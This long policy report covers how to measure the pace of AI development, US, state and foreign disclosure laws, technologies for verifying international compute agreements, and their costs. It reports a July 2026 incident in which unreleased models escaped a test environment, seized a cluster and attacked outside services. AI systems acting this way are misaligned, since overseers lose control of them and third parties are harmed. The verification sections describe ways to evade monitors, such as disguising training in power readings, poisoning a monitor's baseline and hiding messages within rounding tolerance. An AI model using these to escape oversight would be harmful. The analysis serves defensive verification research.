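The first three categories would reveal the most about the pace of AI development, but IFP finds that US federal and state laws require hardly any public disclosure of them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to the fourth category. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but neither requires disclosures specific to automated AI research, not even indirect signs of how well people are overseeing it. A company could therefore automate most of its research and double its pace without having to report either change.

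In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face's. IFP concludes that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. SB 53, for instance, counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

### Bills in Congress

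The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* would close part of the gap. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would also have to summarize the risks from their internal models every three months and hire an outside auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed organization to assess them at least every six months.

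These six-monthly assessments could measure the pace. Assessors would be entitled to unredacted records and would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first, as Anthropic could with METR's report. If assessors gave each company's best internal model the same tests every time, they could calculate a first, very uncertain acceleration factor after three reports. But under the bill, assessors would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The bill doesn't mention how fast the company's models are improving, so the Commerce Department would have to add that through its rules for assessments.

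The thresholds also have gaps. A company that sold nothing and used its models only for research would have no revenue, so it would be exempt from the quarterly summaries and the outside assessments, even though outsiders would know least about such a company. And the department could raise the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 8 × 10²⁴ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 3.5²). The best models at that point would probably still be above the threshold, but a model as capable as today's best could fall far below it.

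The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is the bill that deals most directly with automated research. A developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department of evidence that a model can substantially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer had reason to think this could seriously affect national security or public safety. The duty would apply only if the model showed this ability "when unprompted". Anthropic's engineers ask Claude to write their code, so the company could argue that this work is prompted and that it has nothing to report. Even a clear report would give the government only the date when a model reached the threshold, not a measure of how fast AI development was moving.

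Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office argues in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the US has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with AI. To encourage candor, the bill would exempt reports from public records requests and stop governments from using them to regulate the company that filed them. Agencies could still use a report to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. It is unclear whether tightening a limit on AI research would count as such a response.

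Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party, went to two House committees on July 23 and had not advanced by early September. Moran introduced the incident bill on June 25 as its only sponsor, and it was still in committee in July, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

Congress has since taken up stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three as of December 4, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Rep. Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, but Rep. Jay Obernolte, who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators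 inside companies to test models before they are used, even internally. It is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

The SAFE AI Act is also the first bill to address pacing directly. It would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce with today's measuring tools. Suppose the limit were 14 ECI points a year and a company was improving at 28. Even with low noise and a new record every two months, CAISI would need about six months of releases to be reasonably sure the company was over the limit. By then the company would have gained 14 points instead of the permitted 7, putting it half a year ahead of the limit. CAISI could check a limit on inputs such as research compute sooner, but capabilities could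 still grow faster if the company's methods improved.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At the doubling time METR estimated in November, the time horizon would double five times in that period, making it 32 times as long.

### Publish by choice or by law?

IFP wants companies to publish technical trends voluntarily. It wants the law to protect whistleblowers and to require disclosure only about risk: how companies manage automated research, what incidents occur, and how their models are supposed to behave. Companies have voluntarily published technical details before. In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail, and in 2022, Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute and data. IFP suggests that employees press their companies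 to do so again, with help from industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

One argument for keeping technical trends out of the law is that the measurements change too fast. METR revised its task suite twice in 2026, and a statute that named the January version would now require companies to report a number that METR considers unreliable for the best models. Chan and colleagues' metrics are also new, and nobody knows yet which of them best track research speed. Companies might also manage their figures to satisfy the law, as they already tune models to popular benchmarks.

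Legislators also worry about burdening small companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Rep. Scott Franklin defends the bill's spending thresholds by saying they limit its duties to "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. This answers the objection fairly well, since the companies that know the most about the pace of development are also among the richest.

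The main argument for mandates is that companies can stop publishing voluntary figures as soon as the figures become embarrassing. Companies can also calculate them inconsistently, as Anthropic did with the baseline for its code output. A regulator comparing companies would need them all to use the same method. According to IFP, companies disclose most of the information it wants only to a limited extent or not at all, so voluntary publication has not worked well so far.

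The White House has also chosen a voluntary approach, though its September accord deals with safety controls more than technical trends. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a self-regulatory plan with principles that include internal controls to monitor models' capabilities. The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have now agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They might collect useful data on the pace of AI development, but the companies don't have to let them do so or share their findings with the government.

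A law could avoid some of the problems of both approaches by requiring developers to report, confidentially, a few facts that don't go out of date: when staff first used each model, how much compute its training took, and how much compute went to research each quarter. Researchers could then keep improving the capability tests without waiting for Congress, and the government could match the scores to dates. IFP accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the government, but it generally prefers publication so that outside experts can make their own projections.

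### What a government needs to use the data

Regulators would need technical staff who could tell whether a score rose because models improved or because tests got easier. IFP has recommended that CAISI grow to 184 people, but considers the agency's autonomy more important than its size. It wants CAISI to place staff inside frontier companies, where they could see major research projects and internal models, and to organize a network of outside evaluators. It also wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, so that its measurements reach someone who can act on them.

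Responsibility for frontier AI is currently unclear. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the White House task force that agreed on the December deadlines, while CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. IFP recommends that the White House make Commerce the lead agency on frontier AI, with CAISI supplying its expertise to the agencies that handle biological, cyber and financial risks.

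A government also needs legal authority to demand information from companies. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department subpoena records and testimony to check whether a company had reported everything it should. Without such a power, officials depend on what companies volunteer, on leaks and on employees who come forward. SB 53 protects some of these employees. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticized the July version of the FRONTIER Act for inviting confidential reports from the public without protecting the jobs of employees who file them. The same post noted that this version would have overridden state laws, including SB 53. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

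Companies will share more if they trust the government to keep their secrets. The July FRONTIER Act would give access only to officials with a specific need to know. It would also let companies redact trade secrets from what they publish if they explained each redaction and sent the government a full copy. Officials could check sensitive evidence that the public can't see, but secrecy can also hide the government's own methods.

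### Three testing bodies

CAISI relies mainly on companies agreeing to let it test their models. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* welcomed government testing but objected to relying on laboratory tests of a few models at a single point. The objection is a good one for measuring the pace of development, because a test just before release measures a model's capability but doesn't show how long the company has been using the model or what its researchers have built with it in that time.

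The public can see little of the American process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that an executive order classifies the benchmarking of models' cyber abilities and the threshold that determines which models it covers. The White House had also not published its voluntary framework for early access to models, although the order did not classify it. If CAISI found that the pace of progress had doubled, outsiders might be unable to check the finding or even learn of it.

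The government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer showed that it has more power in practice than these voluntary agreements suggest. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable, since governments have long reviewed technology with military uses. But it warns that a process based on White House discretion could become permanent without any input from researchers or the public.

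The EU AI Office has the clearest legal authority of the three. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But most frontier models come from American companies, and the office has much less power over what those companies do before they offer a model in Europe. It can more easily learn how much compute a released model took to train than how an unreleased one is changing research.

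The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) without legal power to demand access, so it depends on companies' cooperation. Even so, it has produced one of the clearest public records of a capability changing over time. The institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over its small, weakly defended network. On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every run they completed, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on that network.

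The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is the most useful for measuring change because it used the same network. The result may overstate the danger to a well-run company, since the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute can't calculate a rate of change from the eight months between April and December because nobody knows how much harder the second network is than the first. To do so, it would have to run a series of models on the same networks and record how far each got. It would also need a harder network soon, since the newest models have saturated this one.

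### China and South Korea

China mainly collects information about AI services offered to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessment focuses on training data and on whether the model produces forbidden content. Regulators can count new services and see who runs them, but the rules do not cover models that a company keeps for its own research. Regulators also could not tell from a rise in registrations whether the best Chinese models were improving faster.

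South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the American state laws. It requires developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry could build up a series of comparable results by asking for the same tests each time, but the law, like SB 53, is about managing risk and does not require developers to measure progress.

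## Checking another country's AI development

Companies report to their own governments, which can check the reports with subpoenas, fines and protected whistleblowers. This works because a government usually wants to know the truth about its own companies. But if the US and China both promised to restrain their developers, each government might gain by letting its companies carry on in secret. A company would then have reason to file a false report, its auditor might have reason to sign it, and the government would have no reason to punish either. A rival state may therefore have little reason to trust a measurement that satisfies a domestic regulator. METR, for example, relied on Anthropic's own scores for unreleased models. American officials might accept such scores because they can prosecute the company, but Chinese officials cannot.

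The country being checked also has reason to distrust foreign inspectors, who would be well placed to steal a model. A verification tool therefore has to prove one narrow claim while revealing almost nothing else. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, assumes a "covert adversary", who exploits any gap but complies where monitoring would probably expose a false claim. The tools only have to make cheating risky for such an adversary, not impossible.

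According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is and that it follows the rules. They also have to rule out undeclared work at known data centers and hidden data centers elsewhere. Intelligence agencies would do most of the searching for hidden sites. IFP describes four types of technology for checking known sites.

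| Family | What the inspectors receive | What it can prove | What stays private | Fits installed hardware? | How far along |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meters | Power or current readings | Roughly what kind of work the chips are doing | Code, data and models | Yes | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
| Secure chip functions | A signed report from the chip | Which software ran | The data that the software processed | Only on recent chips, in a basic form | Basic form on sale; stronger forms need years of research |
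| Spot checks | Fingerprints of the records, and the results of re-running a sample | That the sampled work matches its declaration | The records, which only a secured facility sees | Yes, with added network equipment | Working software for inference; network equipment only designed |
| AI inspector | A short answer, such as yes or no | Whether the data it saw breaks an agreed rule | Everything except the answer | Needs secure chips to run on | Working prototype, not yet suitable for rival states |

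### Reading the power supply

In each step of training a large model, the chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks the cycle in a site's total power use, even when its timing drifts. Given five minutes of simulated readings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take only two readings a second, and inspectors could clamp it onto a cable at an existing site.

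The researchers also simulated eight ways to hide training. Only varying the amount of work in each step enormously defeated the program. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings, but the program still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small training experiments, varying the work this much took 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model, so the meter would slow down even an operator who escaped detection. But nobody has yet tried the detection method on a real data center, and other kinds of work with a regular cycle can also trigger it.

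Measurements on real hardware so far come from single chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. A chip also reports its own power use, but the operator's software reads those figures and could forge them or replay old ones. Training was hardest to detect when it changed only a small part of the model and was disguised by mixing it with ordinary inference. Detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, until the researchers added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when the model is updated.

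Inspectors can't anticipate every way to disguise prohibited work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore tests a monitor that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

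The monitor's weak point is the recording used to define permitted work, because inspectors have to make it on the operator's chips. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in the recording would exceed it. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 genuine ones, just enough to make up 5% of the total, raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed every window of one disguised training run. The monitor still flagged undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem.

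Meters are also much better at showing what kind of work is running than how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings alone put only a weak limit on the amount of hidden computation, but that re-running the declared work and adding other restrictions tightens the limit sharply.

### Chips that vouch for their software

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how some chips can prove what software they are running. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing reports. As software loads into an isolated area of the chip, the chip computes a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It then signs a report listing the hashes, which the inspector compares with those of the agreed software. The report must also include a number the inspector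 has just chosen, which shows that it is new. The manufacturer publishes certificates showing that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

The proof therefore depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer, which is a serious problem between rival states. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that Nvidia had not helped the US government fake a signature, and an American inspector would have to trust Huawei in the same way. Each side could examine the other's chips, but a survey cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Flaws built into the silicon also cannot be patched.

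Nvidia documents a basic version of these functions, Confidential Computing, for its H100 and B200 chips. But none of the four AI vendors that *Beyond Training* (2026) studied offers it through its customer interfaces. A signed report also covers only the chip that signs it, so an operator could run permitted software on that chip and forbidden software on another.

A chip that reliably counted its own operations would be more useful for a limit on compute. The H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty most needs, including secure counters, are the least mature. It cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the new chips to become widespread. If work started now,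 the chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034, but leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028.

### Re-running a small sample

Inspectors could re-run a few declared computing jobs in a secured facility and compare the results. Tax authorities similarly audit only some receipts, because the possibility of an audit deters most people from cheating.

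Inspectors first have to stop the operator from rewriting its records once it knows which ones they will check. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting devices on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The devices hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data. If the inspectors later pick a hash, the operator has to supply the matching data to the secured facility. Optical splitters let the operator confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. The devices would not detect hidden work inside the building, but they would make it hard to get the results out. So far, the system is only a specification, and it depends on guards or cameras to rule out other connections.

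How many records do the inspectors have to check? Suppose an operator declares that a site with 100,000 chips only serves customers. Each record covers one chip for one hour, which gives 72 million records in a 30-day month. In fact, the operator trains a model on 1% of the chips and files false records for them. If the inspectors choose at random, and every false record they check fails,

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − false share)^(number of checks)

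With 300 checks, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. The table gives the chance for other cases.

| Share of records that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,200 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (1,000 chips) | 63% | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% (100 chips) | 10% | 26% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% (10 chips) | 1% | 3% | 27% | 95% |

The number of random checks inspectors need for a 95% chance of finding a false record is about 3 divided by the share of records that are false. If 1% are false, 300 checks are enough, even if they cover only one record in 240,000, because the total number of records makes almost no difference. A violation involving only ten chips would be hard to catch, but ten chips cannot train a frontier model. However, an operator with twenty sites of 100,000 chips each could get 2,000 chips by using 0.1% of each site, and inspectors would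 then need about 3,000 checks across all the sites for the same chance of detection.

Checks are less reliable in practice. If re-running a job exposes only half of the false records, inspectors need twice as many checks for the same chance of catching one. Genuine records that fail the check are a bigger problem. If 0.1% of genuine records failed, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a cheater could dismiss a real discovery as a false alarm too.

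Honest records could fail an audit because of rounding. AI chips add up long lists of numbers in parallel and round as they go, so adding them in a different order changes the last digits. Auditors usually accept an approximate match, but a cheat could hide messages or extra work within the tolerance. Cankaya showed that this tolerance is mostly unnecessary. Apart from a few operations whose order is random, the results repeat exactly if the auditor knows the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip was handling at once. Cankaya's software emulator, which runs on ordinary processors, reproduced the results of several kinds of Nvidia chip bit for bit, so an auditor wouldn't need the same hardware as the operator.

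*DiFR* (2025) offers a simpler check, which compares a model's output with that of a trusted copy using the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, this check can detect almost perfectly whether the operator swapped in a less precise version of the model. Both methods have working software, but they cover inference, while most agreements would be meant to limit training. Re-running a whole frontier training run would be far harder.

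### An inspector that answers yes or no

Answering some questions, such as whether an experiment was safety research, requires understanding confidential documents. An AI system could read the documents, give a short answer and then erase what it had read. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a working prototype with published code. Both sides sign a plan that specifies the data, each step of the analysis and the permitted output. An open-source language model then carries out the plan inside a secure area of a chip. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a workshop paper on the same idea, adds that neither side can widen the questions unless the other signs again.

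The plan can limit the inspector's output to a single bit, enough for a yes or a no. An inspector that reported once a week would reveal at most 52 bits a year, whatever went wrong inside the chip. If it wrongly reported a violation, the accused side could submit more evidence to the same system. A public log would record failed appeals so that nobody could quietly keep appealing until they succeeded.

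Choosing the model is difficult. If its weights are public, the operator can practice on a copy until it finds a document that fools the inspector. If they are secret, one side may suspect that the other has built in a way to leak information. A commenter on the post suggested using five models from five countries and releasing an answer only if a majority of them gave it. They also warned that an operator could tamper with the data before submitting it, and preferred an inspector that could query the data center directly.

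The prototype depends on the same manufacturers' certificates as other secure chip functions, and its developers say that hardware and software flaws would need much more care if it were used between the US and China. It is closer to practical use within one country, where an outside evaluator could set up a weekly check and return regularly to confirm that the company hadn't disconnected it.

### A field of about fifty people

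IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and that most of the promising technologies have no working prototype. The experiments of 2026 improve on that, but nearly all of them involve a single chip, a simulation or a small piece of software, and none has tested a method against a government determined to cheat.

IFP wants the US to create an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to decide what each technology must demonstrate and by when. The consortium would lend test hardware to researchers, who currently struggle to get it, and offer prizes for solving well-defined problems. One such problem is reducing the computation needed for cryptographic proofs, which can show which model produced an answer without revealing anything else. These proofs currently take far too much computation to use with frontier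 models.

A larger competition would give each team a small cluster of chips and have the teams negotiate mock agreements. Teams could win prizes by cheating without getting caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. IFP concedes that no contest would match the efforts of a real intelligence service, but this one would test the tools much harder than their inventors do. The consortium would then build a pilot data center to find out whether the components work together at an acceptable cost.

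If the US government leads this work, foreign governments may distrust the technology it helps to develop. IFP acknowledges this but considers speed more important than foreign participation. That is a reasonable choice for building prototypes, but a rival that had no part in the design would probably insist on examining everything again, which would use up some of the time saved.

Tools can compensate for each other's weaknesses if those weaknesses differ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that many mechanisms that are inadequate alone could be effective together. For example, spot checks reduce the amount of work a meter can miss, and a meter can reveal work that never appeared in the records. Combining tools helps less if they all share a weakness, such as a compromised chip.

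### Why an agreement may have a time limit

Even good verification may not keep an agreement stable indefinitely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it restarts after two years, it has far more compute and needs only 5.7 months. The capability gap is unchanged, but the leader has less than half as much time to discover the breach and respond.

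In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0. A secret advance is worth 3.2 if the other side finds out too late. If it finds out in time, it restarts its own program, and both end up in the race. The pause therefore holds if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × (1 − chance of detection) + 1.0 × chance of detection

The break-even chance of catching a breach is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. The less time there is to catch one, the more intensive monitoring must be to reach that chance. Each country will give up at most 1.5 in value for this monitoring, which is the difference between the value of the pause and the value of the race.

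| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, which limits how long the pause can last. Halving that cost would extend the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the pause from starting. Requiring both sides to do the same amount of safety research would make cooperation more valuable and extend the limit to 25.5 months. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the limit would fall to 10.9 months.

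These dates are illustrative and are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence, and assumed that the leader's own secret advance would take a fixed 12 months to become decisive. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. If the contest were instead to be first to surpass human experts in every field, a secret restart by this follower would not be decisive, because the leader would still get there first.

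The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it implies that a pause is harder to sustain between closely matched rivals. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, the two countries could not sustain a pause.

Deterrence at 32% would also leave a 68% chance that a breach succeeded, which many governments would find unacceptable. By Gan's formula, cutting that chance to 5% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 6.7, more than four times what it gains by cooperating. Cheap monitoring is therefore very important, but none of the four technologies is ready to provide it yet.

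### What inspectors could check today

Two countries that wanted an agreement now would have to rely more on people than on devices. Each could declare its data centers and chips and let the other's inspectors count them. Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan discusses, uses such declarations and counts, and confines training to clusters that inspectors audit. Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower programs could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but they expect the technical methods will remain evadable until research advances.

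With these tools, simple limits are much easier to check than detailed ones. Inspectors can confirm that a site is switched off by checking its power supply, because a site that draws almost no power can't be doing much computation. To enforce a rule that allowed inference but not training, they would have to tell the two apart on running chips, which researchers have done only in the laboratory and in simulations. A rule that limited capabilities research to 20% of compute would also require them to know the purpose of each job. An auditor with full access and the backing of domestic law might manage that, but an inspector from a rival country would have neither. IFP describes an even more detailed rule, which would permit reinforcement learning only if it makes models safer, and concedes that this may be impossible to verify even in principle.

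Blunt limits also leave less room for argument over measurement errors or what counts as safety research. If a site must be off, a large power reading shows a violation. But switching off a site also stops customer services and safety research that neither country wanted to restrict.

In Gan's model, the time to catch up shrinks only because compute keeps growing. Switching chips off would not stop this if both countries kept buying more, since either could turn them all on at once. An agreement would therefore last longer if it also limited the number of chips. That would be another blunt limit, which inspectors could check at declared sites by counting chips.

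## What measurement costs in money, staff and computing

An individual can afford to run a public benchmark, but a government that counts a rival's chips has to pay inspectors for years. Even the expensive tools cost little compared with what developers spend on AI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, or about $4.6 million an hour.

### Testing a model

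Testers pay for the tokens a model uses, for any chips the tasks require, and sometimes for a second model to grade the answers. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the cost of running each of a range of benchmarks once.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
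| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and files | $8 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Works on seven AI research problems | $140 to $840, for chips alone |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

Prices vary widely because developers charge very different rates per token and the software that lets a model use tools can multiply the number of tokens. Paying more doesn't reliably produce a better score. On the 555 business tasks of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a pass cost $191 with Claude Opus 5 and $16 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored slightly higher.

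A capability index costs more to run because it combines many benchmarks. The Decoder reported in June that a full run of the Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic spends $40 billion a year on compute, or about $10,000 every eight seconds.

The price has probably risen since then, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing easy tests with longer ones. In June, the average cost per task ranged from $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $3.25 for Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost $3.26 per task in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, September 9, 2026), but $6.24 on a newer version of the index (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*). Claude Fable 5.1, apparently at the same setting, went from $2.72 per task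 in a September 1 post (Artificial Analysis, 2026) to $10.85 in a later listing (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.1*). Within about three months, testing the same model became two to four times as expensive per task.

Repeating the tests multiplies the cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once through nine benchmarks. Hugging Face calculates that eight runs would have cost $320,000. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the project skipped one model on a web-browsing benchmark because that test would have cost about $20,000.

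Running a benchmark eight times reduces the random error in its score by a factor of at most √8, or about 2.8. It doesn't reduce the error from the choice of tasks, which matters more for measuring the pace of development, so the money would often be better spent on new tasks.

### Paying people

Someone has to write each new task, and measuring a time horizon also requires people to attempt it. At METR's rate of $50 an hour, four attempts at a 160-hour task cost $32,000. That rate may be too low to attract the right people. METR (2026) believes that cutting developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour in its productivity trials changed who took part. At $150 an hour, the four attempts would cost $96,000.

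RE-Bench shows how much more people can cost than chips. It compares models with human experts, who made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. That is up to 568 hours of work, or $28,000 to $85,000 at METR's two rates, whereas the chips for one pass by a model cost at most $840. The human attempts are a one-time expense because every later model can be compared with the same results.

Staff time also limits how many models METR can test. Several reviewers have to check suspicious runs, and METR says it may skip releases because of limited capacity. After its May update, it still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

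METR has not put a price on its assessment at Anthropic, which took about half a year of one person's work. IFP's proposal for CAISI budgets $84 million for 184 people, or about $457,000 per person, including pay, equipment and all other expenses. At that rough rate, the assessment cost about $230,000, excluding Anthropic's tokens and its employees' time. METR's donors paid for its staff.

Congress would pay for CAISI. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has recommended a similar $50–100 million a year. IFP considers its own figure a minimum, since managing a response to automated AI research would probably take far more people. Still, Anthropic spends $84 million on compute in about 18 hours, and that sum would also pay for work on biological, cyber and financial risks.

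### Buying hardware to test verification

Verification researchers need the same hardware that AI companies use. IFP estimates that a single advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster perhaps tens of millions. University labs can't afford this, and companies have little commercial reason to buy it for them. IFP therefore wants AI and cloud companies to donate hardware, philanthropists to fund prizes, and the government's research agencies to pay for the underlying science.

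Once the tools exist, the computing they need may be cheap. Re-running 3,200 single-chip, one-hour jobs a month would give inspectors a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. At Hugging Face's rate of $2.50 per hour for an H100, that would cost $8,000 a month. The secured building, guards and tamper-resistant equipment would cost far more. Checking jobs that run on thousands of chips at once would also cost more, because inspectors can't re-run one chip's share in isolation.

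### An official estimate of the reporting burden

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. In its notice in the Federal Register (2024), the department estimated that reporting would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, and that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. That works out to about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, or about two weeks of one person's work per quarter, and would rise to 1,000 hours a year each if only five companies had to report.

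The notice gave no cost in dollars for those hours. At CAISI's rate of $457,000 per person a year, or about $220 an hour, 333 hours would cost $73,000 and all 5,000 hours would cost $1.1 million. The estimate covers answering the survey, but not the safety tests whose results companies would have reported or the officials needed to read the answers.

CCIA (2024), a technology industry association, objected that quarterly reports would burden companies too much and leave the department a lot to review quickly. It asked for reports once or twice a year, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. Yearly reports would be a poor trade for anyone trying to measure the pace of development. Even if they cut the work by three quarters, each of the 15 companies would save only about $55,000, and the government might learn of a change nine months later than it would from quarterly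 reports.

The proposal already spared companies from repeating what they had told the department in a survey that January, and a company with nothing new to report could simply say so. But President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on his first day in office in January 2025 (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

### Three budgets

The 2024 estimate covers one survey. A working system would also need tests, assessors and auditors. The table shows estimated costs for three such systems, based on $457,000 per staff member and the prices above. The quantities are assumptions, and so is the $5 million for equipment at each site, because most of that equipment doesn't exist yet.

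| Package | Item | Assumption | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public measurement | Testing new models | 24 models at $66,000 | $1.6 million |
| | Timing people on long tasks | 20 tasks, 4 attempts each, 160 hours at $150 | $1.9 million |
| | Staff | 10 people | $4.6 million |
| | Total | | $8.1 million |
| Domestic reporting with an audit | Public measurement | As above | $8.1 million |
| | Company reports | 6 developers, 1,000 hours each | $1.3 million |
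| | Outside assessments | 2 per developer a year, with as much work by its own staff | $5.5 million |
| | Auditors of compute records | 4 per developer | $11 million |
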